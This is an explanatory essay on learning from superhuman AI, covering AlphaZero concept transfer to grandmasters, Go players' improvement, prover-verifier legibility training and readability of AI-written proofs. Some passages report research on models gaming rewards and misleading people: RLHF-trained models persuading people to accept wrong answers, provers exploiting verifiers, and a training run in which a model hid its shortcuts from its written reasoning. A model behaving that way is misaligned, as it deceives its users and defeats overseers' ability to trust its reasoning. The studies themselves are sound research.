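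A short argument in words proves that 3x² + 2 is not a square number for any whole number x. A square number leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 3, but 3x² + 2 always leaves a remainder of 2. A picture can also show this. If you arrange 3x² + 2 dots in rows of three, two are always left over, whereas a square number of dots leaves none or one. But the explainer has to know that the proof depends on remainders before they can draw this picture.

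## Can people learn what a superhuman system knows?

When a machine uses an idea that no person knows, someone must extract the idea before anyone can explain it. Board games are the clearest test of whether people can learn such ideas, because researchers can score people's moves and nobody disputes that machines play better. In 2017, a version of Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the world's top player 3–0 at Go, a game in which players place stones to surround territory. According to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, that version lost 89–11 a few months later to a successor that had learned only by playing itself.

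### Finding an idea inside AlphaZero

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes the fullest attempt at concept transfer, which means teaching people an idea found inside an AI system. It is the journal version of *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*. The paper uses M for what the machine knows and H for what people know, and its target is M − H, what the machine knows and people don't. Its standard example is move 37 in the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo had put the chance of a person playing that move at 1 in 10,000, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*.

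Chess players have long used programs to find the best move in a position, but a single move doesn't reveal the general idea behind it. Schut and colleagues looked for ideas that recur across many positions in the play of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. They represented each concept as a direction in the network, which is a list of weights, one for each signal in a layer. Multiplying each signal by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

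The researchers first checked whether AlphaZero's games contained anything that human games lacked. They ran 17,184 positions through the network and counted how many independent directions the resulting signals covered. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and grandmasters' games covered 7,857. In layer 23, the counts were 6,771 and 6,544. The higher counts for AlphaZero are only a rough sign of extra concepts, but the researchers used them to choose which layers to search.

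AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations, so each decision leaves behind a preferred line of play and several rejected ones. If a concept motivates the preferred line, it should score higher there than in the rejected lines. To find such a concept, the researchers solve this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t, j), for every t ≤ T and j ≤ J

Here v is the list of weights, and z⁺(t) is the list of signals after t moves of the preferred line, which is T moves long. The list z⁻(t, j) holds the signals at the same depth in a rejected line that branches off at move j, and J is the latest branching point the researchers use. The quantity ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Keeping it small makes most weights zero, which leaves irrelevant signals out of the direction. For a plan to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

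Setting every weight to zero would satisfy the inequalities as written, so in practice the preferred line has to win by some margin. Suppose a tiny network has three signals, and the margin is 1:

| | Preferred line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one move | (5, 3, 1) | (3, 2, 2) | (2, 1, −1) |
| After two moves | (4, 1, 3) | (2, 2, 2) | (2, −1, 1) |

The smallest weights that work are (0.5, 0, 0). Only the first signal is consistently higher in the preferred line, so the method keeps it and drops the other two. Layer 19 of AlphaZero has 16,384 signals, and nobody has to say in advance what any of them means.

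### Keeping what is new and teachable

Most directions found this way are useless for teaching because they represent familiar ideas or apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues looked for advanced ideas in positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher, so it would score about 61% against the other.

They then tested whether each concept could be taught to a weaker network. They collected positions that exemplified the concept and chose as the pupil the most recent earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the finished program's move in fewer than 20% of them. They trained this pupil to match the finished program on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. In the examples they report, the pupil learned more from the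 concept's positions. Fifty passes through a small set of these had as much effect as 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary training. This test eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

The novelty filter compares two ways of rebuilding a concept's direction v. One uses k directions typical of human games, the other k directions typical of AlphaZero's:

novelty = (error using human directions) − (error using AlphaZero's directions)

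The researchers kept a concept only if this number was positive for every k they tried, which removed another 27.1%. Of 1,000 concepts, about 17 would pass both filters. However, the novelty filter estimates what people know from the moves they have played, and a grandmaster might understand an idea but rarely get a chance to use it.

### Teaching four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all of them current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried to learn the concepts. Each player received a different set of three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each test. The trial had three phases:

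1. The player solved puzzles without help.
2. The player studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred continuations.
3. The player solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first and last phases and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. The players never saw a name or description of any concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
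|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before the lesson and 47% after it. Their scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did not change on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster chose to move White's bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first attacks with the bishop, provoking Black to push a pawn, and then retreats to that square. The pushed pawn leaves Black's king exposed, so White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. Players know each of these ideas separately, but AlphaZero's combination of them goes against the usual advice about the value of pieces. The player who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles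 to solving two of four.

The grandmasters called the ideas "clever" and "something new", but also "not natural". One described the positions as "very complicated".

The trial had no control group, so some of the players' gain may have come from something other than the concepts, such as learning to expect strange, quiet moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with players who search for such moves all the time. However, the weaker networks taught with a concept's positions also got better at random positions, so those lessons had some general benefit. A comparison group could have studied equally odd moves based on unrelated concepts.

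The numbers are also small. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of uncertainty) of 0.12. But an average of 0.85 across eight gains, three ties and two losses must have a standard error of at least 0.3, so the result is less certain than the paper suggests. Schut and colleagues call the trial a proof of concept.

The players could apply the ideas to new positions, which is part of understanding, but it is less clear whether they could explain why the ideas work. Even the researchers found the concepts hard to put into words, and warned that their descriptions might be incomplete. They taught by example because a written explanation might be wrong. People may therefore be able to learn an idea from a machine that nobody can yet explain.

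### Go after 2016

Go provides evidence from far more people, though without a controlled lesson. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to find the best move in each position and estimate the chance of winning after it. They then scored the human move:

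decision quality = 100% − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human's move)

If KataGo's move gives a 54% chance of winning and the player's gives 51%, the player's move scores 97% for quality. The average quality of players' moves changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other superhuman programs in 2017.

Players also departed from known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody had played before. Before 2016, these new moves were on average 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, other moves improved by 0.60 points and new moves by 1.11, which nearly closed the gap. The gains per move are small, but each player makes about 30 of the 60 moves the researchers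 examined in each game.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021) also found an improvement, in 750,990 moves by 1,242 professionals. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of AI's effect on elite players, reports that the quality of these moves stayed fairly level until a free program appeared in 2017, then rose by two percentage points in less than two years. This timing suggests that using a strong program mattered more than watching AlphaGo's games. Younger players improved more than older ones.

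The best evidence that AI caused the improvement is a natural experiment described in the same review. Go players in the South Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

Access to a program lets a player ask about moves that nobody played. A commenter on the writer Henrik Karlsson's site explains that a recommended move is hard to generalise from, because a slight change elsewhere on the board can make a different move best. A player learns more from seeing the sequences that could follow. Schut and colleagues similarly suggest that chess grandmasters could try their own moves against AlphaZero and see how it replies.

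### Did players understand or memorise?

Players could have improved simply by memorising AI moves, as students might memorise an answer key. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- They removed the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining moves still improved.
- They looked at later moves. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence nobody had played before, so players could hardly have memorised the answers. Quality still rose for moves 21 to 50.
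- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's recommendations. These improved too.
- They added 600,000 moves from games between AI programs to the historical record, as if the programs had played them before 2016. Human players' moves still became new earlier in the game, so they weren't just repeating sequences from those games.

These tests make pure memorisation unlikely, but they don't rule out partial memorisation, since a player can remember a local pattern and use it on an otherwise new board. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice may also be one that another program recommends.

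A commenter on the LessWrong post *How Go players disempower themselves to AI* disagrees, claiming that all the improvement comes before move 60 and that play in the decisive later stages is no better. On this view, players copy AI in the opening and lose the benefit once they have to think for themselves. Shin and colleagues can't settle this, because they examined only the first 60 moves, where earlier work had suggested that learning was concentrated. Even if the claim is right, openings may just be where AI's ideas are easiest for people to understand and use.

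Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, followed professional games much further, through the first 200 moves. They measured "tension", or how much the fate of one part of the board depends on other parts. KataGo first estimates who will own each point. The researchers then repeatedly add a stone at a random empty point and record which groups of stones and disputed areas change together. They calculate tension from the strength of these links, so it is high when a single move can affect several fights.

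Tension in professional Go games was fairly steady from 1980 to 2007, rose from about 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then stayed high. Professionals now play games almost as tangled as those of a strong program. Among amateurs, tension falls as players get better, so greater skill alone doesn't explain the rise. AlphaGo can't be the only cause either, since the rise began eight years before its victory, when Go programs were still much weaker than professionals.

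This extends the evidence past move 60, but it covers only the kind of position people play, not how well they play it. A player could reach a complex middle game by copying an opening without understanding it. Cerioli and colleagues also found that in balanced positions human errors increase steadily through the late middle game, while errors by the programs they studied seem to stay low. They conclude that people have learned to play in more complex positions, but that these positions are still harder for people than for programs.

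Players' accounts partly support the sceptics. An MIT Technology Review article, which towforce (2026) quotes on a chess forum, reports that even top players don't understand all of AI's moves. One said, "It seems like it's thinking in a higher dimension." Lee Sedol objects that "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art".

How often a player agrees with AI is weak evidence of copying. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, matches AI's choice more than 37% of the time. But about 40% of the moves in Shin and colleagues' data, which go back to 1950, matched KataGo's. The two figures may cover different stages of the game, but players clearly often chose the same moves as AI before they could have copied it.

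The change in openings may also be smaller than it feels to players. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* finds a burst of change in 2018, but describes it as brief and modest compared with the upheaval of the mid-twentieth century.

The evidence from Go suggests that people learn something between memorised answers and full understanding. Professionals choose better moves in openings they have never seen, so they have learned more than a list of answers. But the studies score only the moves, and a player can develop a good feel for a kind of position without being able to explain why a move works.

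### Beyond AlphaZero and Go

Shogi, or Japanese chess, offers a hint that AI can partly make up for differences in talent. *AI, ageing and brain-work productivity* found that differences in innate ability mattered less among professionals of the same age after AI spread. However, the study measured wins, and one player's win is another's loss, so it can't show whether shogi players as a group improved.

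Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a transformer, the type of network behind language models, that plays chess at grandmaster level. They could read familiar concepts, such as control of the centre, from the internal signals of its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from those of its deeper layers with only 50% to 65%. This could mean that the deeper layers hold more of M − H, but they might instead hold the same human concepts in a form that is harder to read, or drop information no longer needed to choose a move.

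A system that could put its ideas into words might make this kind of searching unnecessary. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) suggests that learning from superhuman models is easier than ever because models can now justify their actions in English. Learning this way depends on the justifications being good, but the general-purpose models that explained chess engines' moves often relied on surface features of the position.

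Kim and colleagues propose testing people who learn from language models as they would test their hypothetical chess pupil, by checking whether the person's judgments of new cases match the machine's. In one of their examples, a person learns from talking with a model that it favours flowery language. The person could then predict which new responses the model would rate highly, but would have learned only the model's preference. In chess, by contrast, anyone who doubts a concept can check it by playing the moves and seeing who wins.

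### What games make easier

The rules of a game never change and the same opening positions recur, so even memorised moves are useful. Better results can therefore make players seem to understand more than they do. In mathematics, by contrast, memorising a new proof without grasping its idea doesn't help someone prove the next theorem.

Fixed rules also made Schut and colleagues' search possible. AlphaZero explores alternative moves and records which ones it rejected, and centuries of games provide a good estimate of what people know. A diagnosis doesn't come with a similar record of rejected alternatives. Mathematicians have a large written record, but much of what they know is never published, so a filter could classify a concept as new when specialists already know it.

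Feedback in games is also unusually quick. A Go player can try a move and see KataGo's estimate within seconds, then repeat this thousands of times. In the epilepsy example, it takes a year to find out whether a patient's seizures return. Lean can check a proof quickly, but this doesn't show whether a reader has understood it.

The grandmasters' greatest advantage was perhaps that they already knew most of the machine's concepts. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that researchers could find many human chess concepts in the network, although it had never seen a human game. The new ideas were largely unfamiliar combinations of familiar ones, so the grandmasters, who were in the top 0.004% of the world rankings, could learn them from a few examples without new vocabulary. Schut and colleagues expect that other learners may need different teaching. A doctor who didn't know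 that enzymes activate some medicines would be unlikely to work out why two drugs clash from a dozen patient records with the correct prescriptions.

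## Can a system be trained to produce work that people can follow?

The grandmasters had to work out AlphaZero's ideas from its moves because nobody had trained the program to explain them. Developers can train language models to write for a reader by rewarding their better attempts, but it is hard to choose what to reward. People can't grade millions of explanations, and measures that need less human effort can reward the wrong things.

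### When only the answer counts

Developers commonly train models to reason by rewarding correct final answers. The text before the answer isn't rewarded, so it can become unreadable without lowering the model's reward. The same can happen when a model learns to write proofs for Lean, because Lean accepts clumsy proofs as readily as clear ones.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school word problems, rewarding only correct answers. The model had already learned from human-written mathematics. With the further training it became much more accurate, but it began solving each question in several ways, and its solutions grew longer. Late in training the solutions were largely unintelligible, even though the answers were still correct.

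*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, a 2026 paper, concludes that rewarding answers alone is not enough to prevent either of two problems. The model's written reasoning may not be what led it to its answer, or it may not be explicit and reliable enough to lead someone else to the same answer. The second problem is worse for someone who wants to understand a result, because a clear and correct proof explains a theorem however the model found it.

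### A game between a writer and a checker

Kirchner and colleagues' remedy was a prover-verifier game, which Cem Anil and colleagues had introduced in 2021 for yes-or-no questions. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, scores how convincing each one is. In the main experiment, the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computation as the prover's.

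The prover plays two roles, depending on its instructions. In the helpful role, it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it should write incorrect solutions that convince the verifier. Training alternates between the two models:

1. The researchers train a verifier on correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems, so that it learns to score the correct ones higher.
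2. They train the prover in both roles against this verifier, until its sneaky solutions are as convincing as its helpful ones.
3. They add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training material and start another round, with both models reset to their original state.

A trick that worked in one round therefore tends to fail in the next, because the new verifier has seen examples of it.

The game has two goals, completeness and soundness. *Completeness* means that the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. *Soundness* means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, however hard a similar prover tries to disguise it. Kirchner and colleagues proved that, for idealised provers that could write anything, the game has a stable outcome exactly when both conditions hold, though real models only approximate this ideal.

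The prover's reward depends on *s*, which is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem:

- If *s* is positive and the solution fits the role, the reward is *s*.
- If *s* is positive and the solution does not fit the role, the reward is −*s*.
- If *s* is zero or negative, the reward is −1.

Suppose the verifier gives four solutions scores of 3, 1.5, 0.5 and −1, which average 1:

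| Solution | *s* | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, very convincing | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Incorrect, fairly convincing | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correct, unconvincing | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Incorrect, very unconvincing | −2 | −1 | −1 |

Oddly, the reward penalises a helpful prover more for a correct but unconvincing solution than for a wrong but fairly convincing one. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but training went worse. They suspect that the two prover roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart by style instead of checking the mathematics.

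The sneaky solutions show what the verifier learned to catch. Early in the first round, one convincing wrong answer to a problem about lemonade sales contained speculation about the seller's motives and relatives and hardly any arithmetic. By the third round, a wrong solution to a problem about painting a flat was orderly except for one slip. It gave 1,150 square feet divided by 400 as 3.25 gallons of paint instead of 2.875, so the answer was that the flatmates should buy four gallons when three would be enough.

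The helpful solutions changed too. In one problem, Aliya is 3 and Shawna is three times as old. In a sample in OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the model at first calculated Shawna's age as 3² = 9, which is right only because Aliya is 3. If she were 4, squaring would give 16 instead of 12. After five rounds, the model stated that Shawna is three times as old as Aliya and multiplied 3 by 3.

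The game doesn't directly reward this improvement. It counts a solution as correct if the final answer is correct, so a bad argument for a right answer can still earn full reward if it convinces the verifier.

### What people could check in 45 seconds

Kirchner and colleagues then tested whether solutions written for a small model were also easier for people to check. They gave 75 people 45 seconds to judge each solution, without a calculator or scratch paper, and collected 15,983 judgments. Each person saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each stage of training.

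OpenAI reported that people took longer and made nearly twice as many errors when judging solutions from a model trained only for correct answers than when judging the original model's. With the helpful prover, people became faster and more accurate over successive rounds, and ended up judging its solutions about as well as the original model's. The game therefore kept the solutions readable as the model improved, but did not make them easier to check than at the start.

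The game also left the model less accurate than training only for correct answers did, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts accuracy at 60% with the game and 80% with ordinary training. OpenAI says the game achieved half the improvement of ordinary training, so the original model must have been right about 40% of the time.

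The transfer from a small model to people surprised Kirchner and colleagues, and it is the most encouraging result here. But the test measured how well people could check solutions, and people can spot a wrong step without learning anything from the right ones. The judges also already knew all the mathematics involved, so they could follow a problem about paint without learning a new concept. The family doctor, by contrast, has to learn about a second enzyme to understand the epilepsy result.

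The size of the verifier also affected what the prover wrote. With a verifier a tenth as large as the one in the main experiment, training became unstable. In one solution from that run, the prover repeatedly wrote that it would "introduce some useful notations" and then got the ages in the problem wrong. With a verifier as large as the prover, the prover solved problems well but wrote poorly. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can more easily predict, and so exploit, the mistakes of a verifier like itself, though poorly chosen training settings could also explain these results.

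The method needs problems with known answers, at least during training. A system explaining new research would have to learn to write clearly about solved problems and then do the same for unsolved ones. Kirchner and colleagues used only one set of problems, so they could not test whether clear writing carries over even from arithmetic to algebra.

### Separating solving from explaining

The legibility tax may arise because a model has to use the same text both to solve a problem and to explain the solution. To solve the problem, it may need false starts and private shorthand, which a reader doesn't want. Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model solve the problem without having to write readably, and training a second to turn the first one's work into something readable.

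Kim and Lee built such a system. They first trained a solver only to produce correct answers, then left it unchanged and trained a translator to rewrite its solutions. In its helpful role, the translator had to keep the solver's answer and convince a small verifier. In its sneaky role, it received the right answer and had to argue for a wrong one.

| Model | Correct answers on 1,024 test problems |
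|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver plus translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The tax almost disappeared in this test, but Kim and Lee acknowledge that the comparison may exaggerate the benefit of a translator, because the prover in their ordinary game couldn't reason before writing its proof. They also didn't test the translations on people, though they noticed that the translations became shorter and better structured over the rounds.

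Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if it has the same final answer as the original, which was true of 99.8% of the translations. To be faithful in the fuller sense, an explanation must also give the real reasons for the result. A translation that kept the advice to change the epilepsy patient's antidepressant, but gave the stomach instead of the liver as the cause of the problem, would still pass their test.

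Another reason to use a separate translator is that training a model's private reasoning to look good may teach the model to hide things. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results of this small experimental run from Google's safety report. Language about shortcuts became 61% rarer, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%.

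### Rewarding a teacher when the student improves

A verifier only has to judge a solution. Other researchers reward an explanation when it helps a second model, the student, do better. *WST* (2025), a paper on weak-to-strong transfer, has a teacher model write instructions for a problem and then lets the student attempt it several times. The teacher's reward is:

reward = (student's average score with the instructions) − (student's average score without them)

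The second average comes from ten unaided attempts. If the student solves a problem in three of those attempts, and in six of eight attempts after reading the instructions, the teacher's reward is 0.75 − 0.30 = 0.45. The reward is negative when the instructions confuse the student.

In this case the teacher is the weaker model, so its instructions can work by prompting the student to use knowledge it already has. But the family doctor has a teacher who knows more, and a reminder won't supply knowledge the doctor lacks.

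*Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, a 2025 paper from the Japanese company Sakana AI, is closer to the problem of explaining an existing result. Developers often train a large model to solve hard problems and then use its reasoning to teach smaller models. The paper points out that this trains the teacher to find solutions from scratch rather than to write something a student can learn from. The teacher can also learn only from problems it sometimes solves, because it earns no reward on the others.

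Sakana's teachers get the question together with its solution, and have to write an explanation that connects the two. The reward has two parts:

reward = (how likely the student finds the solution after reading the explanation) − λ × (how unexpected the explanation's steps are to the student)

The number λ sets how much the second part counts. Without the second part, a teacher could score well by stating the solution early, since a student that has just read the solution will assign it a high probability. The second part penalises leaps that make sense only to someone who already knows the answer. Explanations from a small teacher with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers in the network) trained students better on competition mathematics and graduate-level questions than reasoning from far larger models did.

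This supports the idea that a good explainer needn't be the system that found the result. But these students learn by training on many explanations, which changes their weights, whereas a person who wants to understand one theorem usually reads one explanation of it.

A tutor trained through conversation may also learn to give away the answer. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* trained a tutor on conversations with a simulated student and rewarded it when the student could solve the problem afterwards. It penalised the tutor if model judges found that it had given away the solution or taught badly. Increasing the penalty improves the teaching but somewhat reduces the student's immediate success.

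*The Assistance Dilemma*, a paper from October 2026, argues that rewarding a tutor for what the student learns is right but not enough, because the reward can encourage either teaching or just giving the answer, depending on how researchers measure learning. A tutor that only told the family doctor to change the patient's antidepressant would earn full reward if the doctor were tested on this patient, but not if the test were about another antidepressant that blocks the second enzyme.

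The paper applied the same training recipe to tutors with 4 to 27 billion parameters. On MathDial, a collection of mathematics tutoring conversations, the 27-billion-parameter one had the highest teaching-quality score of all the tutors tested and the highest win rate against human teachers. The quality scores came from a model trained to judge teaching, so they don't show that anyone learned more.

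### Whether a student model can stand in for a person

Student models often make mistakes for different reasons than people do. *The Assistance Dilemma* notes that they lack human working memory, feelings and the misconceptions people develop growing up. A model can refer back to every line of a ten-page explanation at once, so it has little need for the reminders and pauses that help a person. It may also have read about liver enzymes thousands of times, so a single mention could be enough for the model but useless to the doctor.

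A teacher can also learn the quirks of one student. *The Assistance Dilemma* used a single student model that never changed, and recommends training against a varied group in future. Limiting what each student knows may help, as Cao and Huang did when they hid parts of a prerequisite graph from simulated users. A teacher that practised on students with different gaps would at least have to find out what each student didn't know. But it is difficult to hide a concept from a model that has already learned it, and the model may still answer better than a student who lacked the concept would.

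The transfer that Kirchner and colleagues found is some reason for optimism, because it shows that a model can stand in for people in at least one task, checking. Checking is probably the easiest task for this to work in, because a missing step is a problem for almost any reader, while the best example or analogy depends much more on what the reader knows. A direct test would have one group learn from a tutor trained this way and another from the same model before the training, then give both groups new problems to solve without help.

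### Rewarding what people prefer

People can also supply the reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the main model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If people favour clear answers in these comparisons, the main model should learn to write clearly.

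Raters can tell whether an answer sounds clear more easily than whether it is right. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and raters approve 90% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones, for an overall approval rate of 75%. If the model learns to make its wrong answers persuasive enough that raters approve 65% of them, overall approval rises to 82.5%. To get the same increase by giving more correct answers, it would have to halve its error rate to 15%.

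*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a 2024 paper, found this effect when models answered questions about long passages and wrote programs. After training on human feedback, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. People with limited time accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. The researchers had not asked the models to deceive anyone.

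To test whether the reward was the cause, they trained models again with a reward for true correctness, which required a program to pass every test and an answer to match the known one. The rate at which people accepted wrong work rose much less than before. For programs, people's confidence also became a better guide to whether the work was correct. But the explanations of answers about the passages were generally unconvincing, and people often marked themselves as unsure. Rewarding correctness thus removed most of the incentive to mislead, but it did not reward good explanations.

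Kirchner and colleagues saw a similar danger when they dropped the two roles and rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier. The prover learned to exploit the verifier's weaknesses, and in many runs its accuracy fell below 20%. Retraining the verifier on these failures made it harder to fool, but in a small pilot study, people did not get significantly better at judging the solutions. The pilot had design flaws, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the reward for correctness was important to the full game's success.

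Approval is also a poor guide to whether people can follow an answer, since the Copilot users in Palta and colleagues' study did not seem to mind replies above their level. Preferences are more useful for things readers can judge, such as whether an explanation is patronising or discouraging. The tutors in *The Assistance Dilemma* received no reward for encouragement or rapport, and the paper names this as a gap that future rewards should fill. A developer could combine ratings of tone with a reward for how well students do on new problems, so that friendliness could not make up for a failure to teach.

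## Why are many AI-written proofs hard to read, and how are they being made readable?

Researchers who train models to explain mostly use problems that people have already solved. In 2026, AI systems began to settle famous open problems in mathematics, sometimes with proofs that nobody had read in full. Mathematicians have since been trying to work out why these proofs are hard to follow and who should make them readable.

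### The proofs of 2026

The first major results of the year were fairly easy to absorb. *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (Boldt, 2026) describes three of them. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and a group of experts wrote an article explaining the disproof. In July, a model proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a well-known problem about networks, with a short proof that needed one new trick. Later that month, a short counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra appeared on social media without explanation. Other people soon posted explanations written with help from language models.

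OpenAI's proof of 8 September was much longer. It shows that in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, a smooth flow under a smooth outside force can reach infinite speed in a finite time. This was one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, reports that some 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. It came as a 166-page text with 616,000 lines of Lean code. When Gamburd wrote, soon afterwards, nobody had publicly said they had read the whole text.

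On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly one in eleven. OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. About 42% came with a complete Lean proof, but four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

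Checking what a proof establishes can be much easier than seeing why it works. One of the October papers proves, in 199 pages, that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros in a region where nobody had been able to rule them out. An expert can quickly confirm what the model proved, because the formal statement takes up only nine lines of Lean, but has to read the 199 pages to learn why it is true.

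On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's Claude model. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes it as about 17 million lines of Lean with no paper for human readers. The Lean community checked whether the formal statement was the right one and whether the code exploited a bug in Lean, but these checks did not explain the argument.

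Alpöge first said that a written version of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called this figure a joke, and puts the real length at 60,000 pages. Reading that at 20 pages a day would take about eight years. But the page count is a poor guide to how much there is to understand, and Alpöge expects most of the argument to turn out to be unnecessary. The Navier–Stokes text has one page for every 3,700 lines of Lean, and at that rate the Riemann proof would fill about 4,600 pages.

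Landymore contrasts the 60,000 pages with a human-written paper of fewer than 1,000 pages on the same problem. However, Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in a 940-page draft within hours, so the draft doesn't show that a short proof exists.

### How models prove Euclid's theorems

Many AI-written proofs may be hard to read partly because models build their arguments from different steps than people do. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, tested this on Euclid's *Elements*, which proves 465 propositions about geometry and numbers from a small set of starting points. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 prove every proposition three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra prove each one once.

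For each proposition, a separate AI agent received the statement and a list of what it could cite: five postulates, five common notions, 132 definitions and all the earlier propositions. It did not receive Euclid's proof. The agent had to write a proof and list everything the proof used. The researchers then compared that list with the citations in Thomas Heath's English translation of Euclid, using a standard measure of overlap:

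overlap = (items that both proofs cite) ÷ (items that at least one of them cites)

If one proof cites four items, the other cites six and they share three, they cite seven different items in total, so the overlap is 3 ÷ 7, or 0.43. The overlap averaged about 0.68 between two runs of Opus and about 0.37 between Opus and the human text.

The models also relied much more on the foundations (the definitions, postulates and common notions). The table shows the share of citations that went to the foundations and how an AI judge classified each proof in comparison with Euclid's.

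| | Citations to foundations | Average length (words) | Same citations as Euclid | Same route, different detail | Different route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 13% | 314 | | | |
| Opus 4.6 | about 40% | 568 | 4.6% | 68.2% | 27.2% |
| Fable 5.1 | 40% | 702 | 6.0% | 86.7% | 7.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.5% | 375 | 1.9% | 63.4% | 34.6% |

Opus made seven to ten errors per run, which it then had to correct. The judge found no errors in the two newer models' proofs.

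Li and colleagues call this style "building from the ground up". One example is Proposition 18 of Book 5, which states that if a is to b as c is to d, then a + b is to b as c + d is to d. Euclid proves this by contradiction, using three earlier propositions. The AI proof cites none of them and instead checks directly that the new ratios satisfy the definition of proportion.

A plausible explanation is that people prove theorems partly to avoid repeating the work behind them, whereas a plain list of permitted items does nothing to steer a model towards the later ones. When Opus took a different route from Euclid, about 47% of the items that only Opus cited were ones that Euclid's citations ultimately depend on. In those cases, Opus was often re-deriving a result that Euclid had simply cited.

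Some of the difference comes from record-keeping, because Heath's text leaves many uses of definitions unmarked, while the models had to list everything. Opus cited foundations about 1,430 times per run, compared with about 250 times in Heath's text. It also cited propositions more often, about 2,150 times to 1,640, so it was not avoiding established results. But the propositions it cited tended to come from earlier in the book than those cited in Heath's text, which differences in record-keeping alone don't explain.

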